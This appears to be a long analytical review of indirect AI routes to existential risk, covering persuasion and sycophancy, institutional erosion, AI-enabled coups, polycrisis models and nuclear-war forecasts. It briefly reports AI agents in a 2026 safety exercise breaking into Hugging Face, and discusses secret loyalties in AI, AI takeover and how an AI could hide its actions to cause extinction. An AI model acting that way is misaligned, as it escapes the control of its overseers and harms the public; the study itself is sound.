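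Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, would cause a different kind of failure. A minister who hopes that an outbreak will be mild might ask whether the figures support that view and receive a persuasive list of reasons to think so. A citizen who thinks the outbreak is a hoax might receive an equally persuasive list from the same system. Both would become more confident, and they would find it harder to agree on what to do. A leader who suspects a rival of planning an attack could become more certain in the same way.

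The persuasion experiments do not measure the danger of models agreeing with people, because the researchers told the models to change people's minds. Similar problems already exist without AI, since newspapers often repeat the same agency report and ministers have advisers who tell them what they want to hear. One advantage of a shared AI system over these sources is that its developer could correct an error for all its users at once, if somebody noticed it in time.

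### How AI could improve judgement

The abilities that make AI persuasive can also help people give up false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, cite experiments in which conversations with AI led people to reject conspiracy theories and others in which they led people to adopt them. Ethan Porter, a misinformation researcher who took no part in the 2025 studies, told Scientific American that the successful use of facts is encouraging in itself, because it means that evidence can change the minds of people who initially disagree. The philosopher Adina Roskies replied that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate.

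Whether AI persuasion leaves the public better informed therefore depends on what it replaces. Much human campaigning is selective or misleading too. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A health ministry could use one of the more accurate models to answer people's worries about a vaccine at any hour, in more conversations than its staff could manage. The same experiments suggest that most of the effect would wear off within months, so the ministry might have to repeat the effort.

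AI can also check facts on a scale that people cannot. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is a strong result, but it is for political claims, many of which people have discussed for years. In the first days of an epidemic, the web may not yet contain the right answer, and the checking model may share the mistakes of the model it is checking.

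An AI system could also forecast how fast an outbreak would spread under different measures. Officials could compare its past forecasts with what happened, so a confident but unreliable system would be less likely to keep its influence than one that gave ordinary advice. However, officials would have very few past forecasts to check for engineered pandemics or nuclear crises, where good judgement matters most, though they would have many for seasonal influenza.

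The balance between these benefits and the harms may depend on whether people in a society already trust accurate sources. If they do, AI could help those sources answer more questions, but otherwise it might mostly help whoever spreads the most appealing false claims.

### From lower trust to catastrophe

For AI to raise existential risk in this way, it has to change what people believe, those beliefs have to affect what they do, and their actions have to make a crisis much worse. The crisis then has to become an existential catastrophe. The experiments provide good evidence about the first step among people who agree to take part. The donation experiment provides some evidence about the second, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from staying at home for a month or refusing a vaccine.

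Evidence about the third step comes mainly from past emergencies such as Covid-19, in which false beliefs were one cause among many. A health service without enough staff or equipment will struggle even if everyone believes its advice. There are no past cases of the last step.

Trust is also difficult to use as a measure. Seger reports that only 43% of people in Britain consider their government trustworthy, but a higher figure would not always make the country safer. If officials wrongly announced that an outbreak was harmless, people who distrusted them might take more care and slow its spread. People need to trust sources that are right and doubt those that are wrong, which is harder to measure than general confidence in government.

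No study has measured how lower trust changes the chance of an existential catastrophe, so even a precise estimate of how much AI had lowered trust would not show how much AI had added to existential risk. A ten-point fall in trust in health authorities might greatly increase the chance that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation, or hardly change it.

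## Weakened institutions and harms that build up

People may believe a warning about a new virus and still be in danger if nobody organises a response. Health agencies, ministries, courts, armed forces and international bodies do most of this work. They detect dangers, decide what to do, coordinate the response, enforce rules and help society recover. In a pandemic, for example, a public laboratory identifies the virus, ministers choose the measures, hospitals share beds and equipment, inspectors check that people follow quarantine, and engineers and teachers restore ordinary services.

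The same institutions deal with many hazards, so weakening them could raise several risks at once by making disasters more likely and recovery harder.

*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), argues that AI systems are likely to destroy civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press, even if people use the systems as intended. Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, while a hospital is an organisation that puts them into practice. Medicine could therefore weaken even if every hospital stayed open, for instance if doctors stopped questioning each other's diagnoses.

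### How AI could weaken a response

Detecting a new disease requires people who can recognise something unusual. If a health agency uses AI to interpret test results, its staff get less practice, and after some years they may not notice when the software is wrong. Hartzog and Silbey add that an employee who takes over from another learns the job and adapts it to new circumstances, but nobody learns it when software takes over. The agency might not discover that it had lost this expertise until a virus appeared that the software did not recognise.

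Decisions could come too late because technology changes faster than the rules. If a regulator needs three years to write a rule and developers release a new generation of models every six months, the rule takes effect six generations late. Officials could try to keep up by letting AI draft and choose policies, but Hartzog and Silbey worry that this would remove the points at which people stop to reflect or disagree. An emergency plan that nobody argued about may contain a mistake that a critic would have found.

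Coordination could suffer if many ministries relied on the same AI supplier. A fault in the supplier's system would affect all of them at once, and a government with no alternative would have to accept the supplier's prices and conditions. Hartzog and Silbey also expect AI to isolate people by replacing some of their dealings with each other. Officials who have rarely worked together may find it harder to cooperate in an emergency.

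A regulator that depends on a company's AI may hesitate to enforce the law against that company. It may also be unclear who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong. The researchers Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, call bureaucratic arrangements that leave nobody accountable "ethics sinks". Recovery could also be slower if the staff who knew how to manage without the software have left.

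Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and think that even the best uses would do substantial harm. But the features they describe don't make this outcome inevitable. A hospital can have its doctors read some scans without AI every month, and a government can buy from two suppliers. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such precautions would last, because people are under pressure to save money and finish work quickly. That pressure will vary between agencies, so some may lose their expertise while others keep it.

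### Ruling without other people's cooperation

When a government handles a crisis badly, citizens and officials can vote it out, take it to court or refuse its orders. Surveillance makes this harder if people stay silent because they think software is reading their messages. A ruler who could govern and fight without other people's help would have even less to fear from them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Today even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse to cooperate. According to the summary, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, those most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Three conditions would help them:

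- AI systems replace human workers and are loyal only to the people in charge.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into AI systems, which others find hard to detect.
- A few people have sole access to superhuman AI for tasks such as hacking, strategic planning and weapons development.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of coup, in which someone subverts existing armed forces, builds a private force controlled by AI, or uses AI while in elected office to dismantle checks and balances. The last might be the hardest to stop, since each step could look like an ordinary reform.

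If the new rulers kept power permanently and ruined humanity's prospects, the coup would itself be an existential catastrophe. A shorter dictatorship could still be a risk factor. Its leader might order a quarantine faster than a parliament could, but might also keep a failed policy because nobody dared to say it had failed. In a nuclear crisis, officers might no longer be able to refuse a reckless order.

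All this assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. To prevent such a seizure of power, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would also reduce the chance that one technical fault disables a whole government.

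### What has happened so far

The cases observed so far are less dramatic, and it is often unclear how much AI contributed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) mentions a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and Pegasus spyware used against civil society in Poland. These cases show that surveillance can threaten political opposition in democracies too, but spyware can copy a politician's messages without AI. AI would matter more if a government wanted to search the messages of millions of people.

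Hartzog and Silbey cite press reports on how the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, used AI to reshape the US government within 100 days. People chose those changes, so AI contributed only to the extent that it made them possible or faster.

AI can't account for the whole decline of institutions, because many were already in trouble. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, and a review of their article in the online law journal Jotwell describes public trust in institutions as falling year after year.

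Institutions have also resisted dependence on suppliers. When companies such as Lexis offered law schools cheap access to legal databases in return for training students to use them, universities built free public collections of legal material. Hartzog and Silbey give this example but remain pessimistic about AI. The legal profession had the skill and motive to build an alternative, and a small health agency might have neither.

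### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each have little effect can together change the climate irreversibly.

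The final collapse could be sudden whether an AI takeover or a build-up of smaller harms causes it. To prevent a takeover, people would mainly have to control one extremely powerful system. On the accumulative hypothesis, no single AI system threatens humanity, and removing one of the smaller harms might not prevent the collapse.

Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. The argument has four steps:

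1. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in an automated trading program.
2. It spreads through connections, for instance when other trading programs respond to the error.
3. It grows. One failure may overload the next part, as when a broken power station leaves others with too much demand, or an effect may return to its source and strengthen it.
4. The whole system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly, much as glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters.

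Kasirzadeh applies this idea to the economy, politics and the armed forces. In one political feedback loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Job losses can add to the pressure if AI puts people out of work, and a military rivalry can give the government a reason to call its critics disloyal.

A small disturbance could lead to a large failure through these steps, but most disturbances do not. Many trading errors disappear within minutes, and power grids have equipment that isolates a fault. To predict a collapse, a researcher would need to know how strong the connections are and how much pressure each part can take. Kasirzadeh leaves this to future work with computer simulations.

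### A collapse in 2040

An imaginary scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER" illustrates the argument. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI runs much of the world's cities and industry by 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories can design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs.

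An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow, and order is harder to restore because people don't trust official information. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they were not built for. Each government is too busy at home to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

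In this story, the earlier harms make the crisis harder to contain. A population that trusted its government might accept rationing until the power came back. Unemployment and distrust make riots more likely, and the division into blocs makes international help less likely.

However, the scenario is a weak example of a moderate shock causing a collapse, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test would be to imagine the same attack in a world without the earlier harms. If that world also collapsed, the attack would explain most of the result. If it recovered within a few months, the accumulated damage would explain why the weakened world did not.

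Under the hypothesis, the trigger need not come from AI. If an ordinary earthquake or a natural pandemic started the collapse, AI would still be a risk factor because it had made the disaster harder to survive.

### The polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales develops a similar idea. A polycrisis is a set of harms that make each other worse. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

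Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study. He compares his method to NASA's practice of looking for ways a space mission could fail without first proving that it will. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the near future, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI agent with unlimited ambitions. He thereby sets aside the usual causes of a sudden takeover at the start of the scenario, but he allows the later crisis to produce conditions that break these assumptions.

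The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. To explain why these harms would interact, he describes four ways AI could reduce a society's general ability to respond to problems.

**Unrest.** Rising inequality could create a group of ambitious people who see no way into the elite and gain support from others with grievances. Bales draws this argument from historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The resulting conflict could weaken the state.

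Responding to AI-enabled attacks would use money and staff needed elsewhere. Bales points to Covid-19, which at its peaks left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Repeated disasters could also leave people too tired or discouraged to act.

**Protected elites.** Rich people could escape some of the damage by using private hospitals or living in gated communities. They would then have less reason to fix the problems, although they might have the most power to do so.

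**Poor information.** False claims could make it harder to agree on what the problem is or what to do about it.

Each of these could make several other harms worse. An exhausted health service, for example, would cope less well with a cyberattack or a biological attack. Bales deliberately concentrates on cases where harmful effects dominate, so his paper does not estimate the net effect. He acknowledges in notes that a dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI carefully, which would reduce later harms, and that AI in government could increase the state's ability to act.

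Bales mentions only briefly, in a note, that a society with less capacity could be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war. His main text describes three other routes to catastrophe. In the first, a few people or states gain extreme power and keep it. In the second, competition leads people to hand control to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. In the third, AI systems take power by force, which would be easier in a society that had already given them much of the control and could not organise resistance.

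Bales's third claim could be true even if a single harm would have caused the catastrophe without the interactions. The claim therefore doesn't show how much the interactions add to the risk.

### Do societies recover between shocks?

Both Kasirzadeh's and Bales's arguments depend on damage accumulating faster than people repair it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of capacity to handle crises. Each shock costs it 10 points, and it regains a few points a year, up to the original 100. The first shock comes at once, and after 12 years the results are as follows:

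| Years between shocks | Points regained per year | Capacity after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 88 |
| 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 76 |

When a shock hits every two years, a small difference in recovery speed determines whether a society loses capacity over time. A society that regains five points of capacity a year recovers fully between shocks, while one that regains three loses almost a quarter of its capacity in 12 years. If a later disaster removed 80 points, the first society would have 20 left and the second would have none.

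AI could make this worse by causing more frequent shocks or by slowing recovery. It could also speed up recovery, for example by helping engineers find faults after a cyberattack. Societies may also learn from each shock and lose fewer points in the next one. The table assumes they learn nothing, and the perfect storm scenario assumes nearly the same.

Feedback loops have a similar threshold. In Bales's example, disinformation harms the economy, which increases unemployment and alienation, and these make people more open to disinformation. If every round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the initial harm. If every round adds 90% as much, the total is ten times the initial harm. At 100% or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody has measured this percentage for the loops that Bales and Kasirzadeh describe, so the existence of these loops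 does not by itself show that they are dangerous.

### How to recognise erosion

Ordinary disruption and the slow erosion of institutions can look alike at first, since both produce accidents, unemployment and angry voters. They should differ in how well a society recovers. If similar computer failures closed hospitals for three days, then five, then nine, the hospitals' ability to recover would be getting worse. Progressively shorter closures would mean that hospital staff were learning to handle the failures, even though the failures continued.

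Cost could also be a sign of fragility. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to Bales. If a later attack of similar strength cost much more, the service might have become more fragile, or it might just have more computers to repair. A researcher would have to tell these explanations apart.

Other signs would be visible before a disaster. An agency could switch off its AI for a day and see whether staff could still do the work. A government could check how long it would take to replace its main supplier. Observers could record whether officials still obey court rulings against the government.

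Researchers could test whether AI caused a loss of expertise by comparing agencies that adopted it early with similar agencies that adopted it later. If expertise fell at the same rate in both groups, something else would probably be the cause. If it fell only after adoption, and stayed low once staff were used to the new system, that would be much better evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's argument.

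Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do for risks to the banking system. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early signs to look for or where the thresholds are. If a society can discover a threshold only by crossing it, monitoring may show that recovery is slowing but not how much time is left.

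### Would the damage be permanent?

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by noting that today's societies are far more connected. Covid-19, for example, started in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Even a global collapse, however, might not be permanent.

Connections could spread a failure to every country, but this does not explain why survivors could never rebuild. Connections can also help with recovery, because a country with working factories can send parts to one without them. The perfect storm ends in blackouts, unrest and wars, which could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave others able to restore electricity and government. The scenario would need something more to make the loss permanent, such as a war that made farming impossible nearly everywhere. The argument better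 supports a weaker version of the hypothesis that Kasirzadeh also mentions, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential.

Bales gives a clearer reason why concentrated power could be permanent. A regime with AI surveillance and autonomous armies would actively prevent reform, whereas people rebuilding after a collapse would have to overcome damage but not necessarily opposition. Such a regime could still fall if its leaders fought each other or its AI systems failed. Bales says it might last for a long time, not that it would last for ever.

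Weakened institutions could raise existential risk even if societies could always recover from institutional failure, because another hazard might strike before they did. For example, a severe engineered pandemic might occur during a ten-year loss of capacity, when a healthy society would have contained it. The added existential risk would depend on how likely a global disaster is to become permanent.

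### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies have more time to adapt to AI than many warnings assume. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing a method, such as language models, using it in products, such as a code editor, and its later spread. Some people first start making simple apps with AI, and software might become highly personalised only later.

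Each stage between a new AI ability and its effects on society takes time, and companies and governments can influence it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many opportunities to intervene. A hospital regulator, for instance, can approve an AI system for scheduling but refuse to let it choose treatments.

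However, AI agents can cause some harm before they are deployed in institutions such as hospitals or ministries. In 2026, agents taking part in a safety exercise broke into another organisation, Hugging Face.

Institutions could also erode even if AI is adopted slowly, since the accumulative hypothesis already assumes that harm builds up over years. Extra time helps only if people notice the damage and use the time to repair it. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the gradual spread of AI through agencies itself weakens those agencies. *AI as Normal Technology* answers fears of sudden change better than it answers fears that institutions will adapt badly.

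Another objection, from the essay *AI is not normal technology*, is that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI will not necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. The essay still accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because strengthening defences is even more important when a technology is unusually powerful.

Those policies centre on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect democratic institutions, develop the technical and policy skills needed for good defences, and take measures that would help however AI develops. They also support some measures that would work only if AI remained under human control. They think limiting who can have dangerous AI is an infeasible, and probably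 counterproductive, way to stop it from spreading.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later reply to a critic, explains that the case for resilience against misuse is separate from the argument about slow economic change. Limiting access relies on a single barrier, which offers no protection once somebody gets past it. With resilience, a criminal who obtains a dangerous model still faces other defences, such as secure computer networks, controls on laboratory supplies and hospitals prepared for an outbreak.

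The argument for resilience is persuasive for harms that many separate defences can reduce. It is less persuasive for a weapon that could overwhelm them all, or for a coup by the people who control the defences. Resilience also depends on the institutions that would weaken under the accumulative hypothesis, so governments would have to build it early, while they still had competent agencies and public support. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments that do not invest in resilience may later have to take more burdensome and less effective measures.

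A Jotwell review of the essay notes that its argument against exceptional restrictions on AI does not apply to ordinary laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. These laws could help prevent the smaller harms from accumulating.

### AI that strengthens public administration

Some uses of AI could improve all five parts of an institution's crisis response. A health agency could use it to notice an unusual pattern of illness, compare possible measures, find spare hospital beds, select laboratories for inspection and plan repairs. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Hartzog and Silbey cite, suggests that policymakers could use computer models to produce more regulatory options and compare their costs and benefits across many variables. He also warns that the models may be brittle and may hide value judgements, and that officials may trust them too much.

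Schmitz and Bryson propose three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. People must remain clearly accountable, staff must be able to verify that the system works, and AI must not reduce the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to serve the public. They think AI used under these conditions could make government more transparent as well as more efficient. A benefits office could meet the conditions by naming the official responsible for each decision, having staff decide a sample of cases without AI, and giving applicants a way to appeal to a person.

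Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations usually weaken such safeguards when they become expensive or slow down the work. The benefits office could make its safeguards harder to weaken by publishing its sample results and letting outsiders check them. If the staff's decisions became less accurate over the years, the office would know it was losing expertise and would still have time to retrain people.

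## What the available estimates show

An estimate of how much AI adds to the existential risk from nuclear war depends on the chance of such a war, the chance that humanity would never recover from it, and how much AI changes both. Forecasters have studied the chance of war in some detail. There is less evidence about recovery, and the effect of AI is the least certain.

### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe

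Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of 401 members of the American public.

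Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts gave estimates from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with higher estimates cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, weaker arms control and new military technologies. People with lower estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on major cities.

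These estimates already include whatever effect each person expected AI to have. Adding an allowance for AI to the 5% would count that effect twice.

A war that killed 10 million people would kill about one person in 800, far from an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters also considered larger disasters, up to human extinction. Williams and colleagues report that the median superforecaster saw a 1.8% chance by 2050, and a 4% chance by 2100, that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10%. The medians for 12 experts were 3.4% and 8%.

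The superforecasters' answers in the two studies are inconsistent. Losing a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, so it can't be more likely than losing 10 million people over the same period. Yet the 2022 estimate for the larger disaster is nearly twice the 2024 estimate for the smaller one, and it is still higher per year after adjusting for the longer period the 2022 question covered. The two groups were not identical, and the first answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war was high. Even so, the gap suggests that skilled forecasters' estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

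Past forecasts are hard to check. In a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar, 79 experts gave a median chance of 20% of a nuclear attack within ten years. There was no attack, but that was the most likely outcome even if the experts were right.

### Events that would change the forecast

Williams and colleagues also asked people how their forecast would change if they knew a particular event would happen before 2030. The table starts from the median expert's forecast of 5%. The last column follows from the others, because the overall forecast is the average of the forecasts with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

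| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of nuclear catastrophe if it happens | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| A conflict between Russia and the US kills over 500 people in a year | 5% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| A state launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 15% | 4.9% |

The last column is approximate, since the medians come from different numbers of experts. Still, it shows why a likely event can matter more than a worse but less likely one. The experts' forecast would fall by almost half if they learned that China would not invade Taiwan, but it would hardly change if they learned that Russia and the United States would not fight before 2030.

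Suppose AI made an invasion of Taiwan five percentage points more likely, for instance by making one side fear that it would soon be too weak to win. The estimated chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 8.7 points higher with an invasion than without one, so it would rise by 0.05 × 8.7, or about 0.4 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because this calculation treats the whole difference as an effect of the invasion. Williams and colleagues asked only what people would believe after learning of an invasion, and an invasion would also suggest that relations between the great powers had worsened in other ways.

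One of their questions bears on the fear of a disarming strike. They asked people to suppose that, by 2030, a panel of experts would agree that better detection had made the missile submarines of China, Russia or the United States significantly less reliable for retaliation. Many people thought this would matter, but they disagreed about whether it would make a catastrophe more or less likely, and the median forecast did not change. The result is some evidence against treating submarine detection as a major source of risk by itself, at least over the next few years. It doesn't cover missile trucks, or how a government might react to a detection system that does not work.

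### What forecasters have said about AI

The same study comes closest to estimating AI's effect in a question about policy. Under this policy, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and would agree not to use high-risk AI models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Nobody thought it would increase the risk. This time, Williams and colleagues asked for the causal effect alone, so people were not supposed to lower their forecast just because such an agreement would be a sign of good relations.

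The median reductions were 0.5 percentage points for the experts and 0.04 for the superforecasters. These figures can't be calculated by multiplying the median percentage reduction by the median forecast, because the two medians may come from different people. Multiplying a fifth by 5%, for example, would give a full percentage point.

The experts expected the AI policy to reduce the risk by 20%, the same as a thorough review by every nuclear-armed state of how it might launch by mistake. They expected a secure communications network for leaders to reduce it by 25%. The experts' median reductions for all six general policies in the study add up to 94%, but the median expert expected the six together to reduce the risk by only half. The policies overlap, as risk factors do, so the AI policy would reduce the risk by less than 20% if a government had already adopted the others.

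The 20% leaves out some of AI's contribution to nuclear risk. The policy would not address a race for military superiority, AI that searches for hidden missiles, or false news that makes the public demand retaliation. It would also leave in place any AI that governments judged low-risk, including systems that make warning safer. The figure is therefore closer to the avoidable harm from one group of uses than to the net effect of AI. Some of the reduction might have nothing to do with AI, because five rival powers would also learn more about each other's nuclear systems by working out such a framework together.

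The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the table. The last row suggests that if nobody launched nuclear weapons by mistake before 2030, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by less than 3%. The experts may have thought that AI in nuclear command would become dangerous mostly after 2030, or that it would do harm by giving leaders bad advice before a deliberate attack. The two surveys also took place months apart, and the experts may not have compared their answers.

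*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker et al., 2022) collected estimates of how likely states were to use AI in nuclear command from some of the most accurate forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make neural networks an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know about it by 2038. They gave a 15% chance for China.

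The 20% and 15% estimates are low partly because of secrecy. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of using neural networks in this way and, if it did, a 35% chance that the public would find out, which makes the chance of publicly known use 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, which makes it about 10%. The forecaster thought China was more likely to use the technology, even though the estimate for publicly known use is only about half as high for China. Taken as estimates of how common AI in nuclear command will be, the 20% and 15% estimates are probably too low.

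Neither project asked people to compare the chance of nuclear war under fast and slow AI progress. That comparison would be much closer to what researchers need.

### Would humanity recover?

Much of the debate about whether humanity could survive a nuclear war concerns nuclear winter. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain would not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight, perhaps for years, and harvests could fail in countries far from the war. Scientists disagree about how much of a modern city would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect. These amounts could determine whether famine killed many more people than the explosions did.

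Whether the loss would be permanent depends on how much damage humanity could recover from, as well as on the number of deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large nuclear war in ten kills 90% of humanity and the rest kill far fewer people. If survivors have a 10% chance of never recovering from the worst wars and a 0.1% chance of never recovering from the others, the chance that a large nuclear war is an existential catastrophe is about 1.1%.

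If better climate research showed that the worst wars were only half as likely, that figure would fall to about 0.6%. If historians showed that survivors of the worst wars had only a 1% chance of never recovering, it would fall to about 0.2%. The assumption about recovery can matter more than the assumption about soot, and we have no past global collapse from which to estimate the chance of recovery.

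The physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied a narrower question, whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by looking for ways AI could use nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change to cause extinction.

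Researchers have concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. They reasoned that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive.

Engineered diseases were a more plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he and his colleagues concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. They found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but that a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

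To carry out any of these plans, an AI system would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that an AI system would not have to hurry, because once it had taken control of the world, it could have billions of years to cause extinction.

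The reply is a strong objection if the AI system itself is the attacker. It is less relevant to a nuclear war that AI helped start by accident, because there might be nobody hunting the survivors. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons applies well to such a war. The study assumed an attacker that used every warhead and wanted everyone dead, and a war between governments would probably do less damage. However, the study did not consider whether the survivors could rebuild civilisation, and an unrecoverable collapse would also be an existential catastrophe.

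A person who wanted to cause extinction with a disease could get the skills they lack from AI. RAND's results therefore suggest that AI could lead to extinction more directly by helping people make pathogens than by making nuclear war more likely.

### What Ord's figures imply

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* make it possible to compare these routes with a takeover by misaligned AI. They are one person's judgements from 2020, and he warned readers not to treat them as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a review by a researcher working with the organisation Convergence Analysis, discusses these figures for the next 100 years:

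| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

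Ord's total of one in six, or 16.7%, also includes engineered pandemics. He attributed a tenth of this total, about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. He put the risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%, so even if a world without great-power war had no nuclear risk, that would account for only 0.1 of the 1.7 points. Most of the 1.7 points must therefore come from great-power war increasing other risks, for example because frightened states build new weapons or rush to develop AI.

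Suppose that removing great-power war would reduce every existential risk by a tenth. The risk from misaligned AI would then fall from 10% to 9%, which would account for one point of the 1.7-point fall in total risk. On these assumptions, AI could be dangerous as a cause of great-power war even though nuclear war adds little to the total. If AI made such a war a fifth more likely, and all the war's effects grew in proportion, existential risk would rise by about 0.33 percentage points. About 0.2 of those points would come from a greater chance of an AI takeover, which counts as direct AI risk. The other 0.13 would be AI's contribution to other catastrophes, which is more than Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war.

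If AI affected only nuclear war, its contribution would be much smaller. Doubling Ord's estimate of nuclear risk would add 0.1 percentage points to the total, a hundredth of his estimate for misaligned AI. Based on the median expert's answer about AI in nuclear command, the proposed policy would cut Ord's nuclear estimate by a fifth, or 0.02 points. Based on the median superforecaster's answer, it would cut it by 0.007 points. Both calculations assume that the policy would reduce the risk of a nuclear war from which humanity could not recover by the same proportion as the risk of any nuclear catastrophe.

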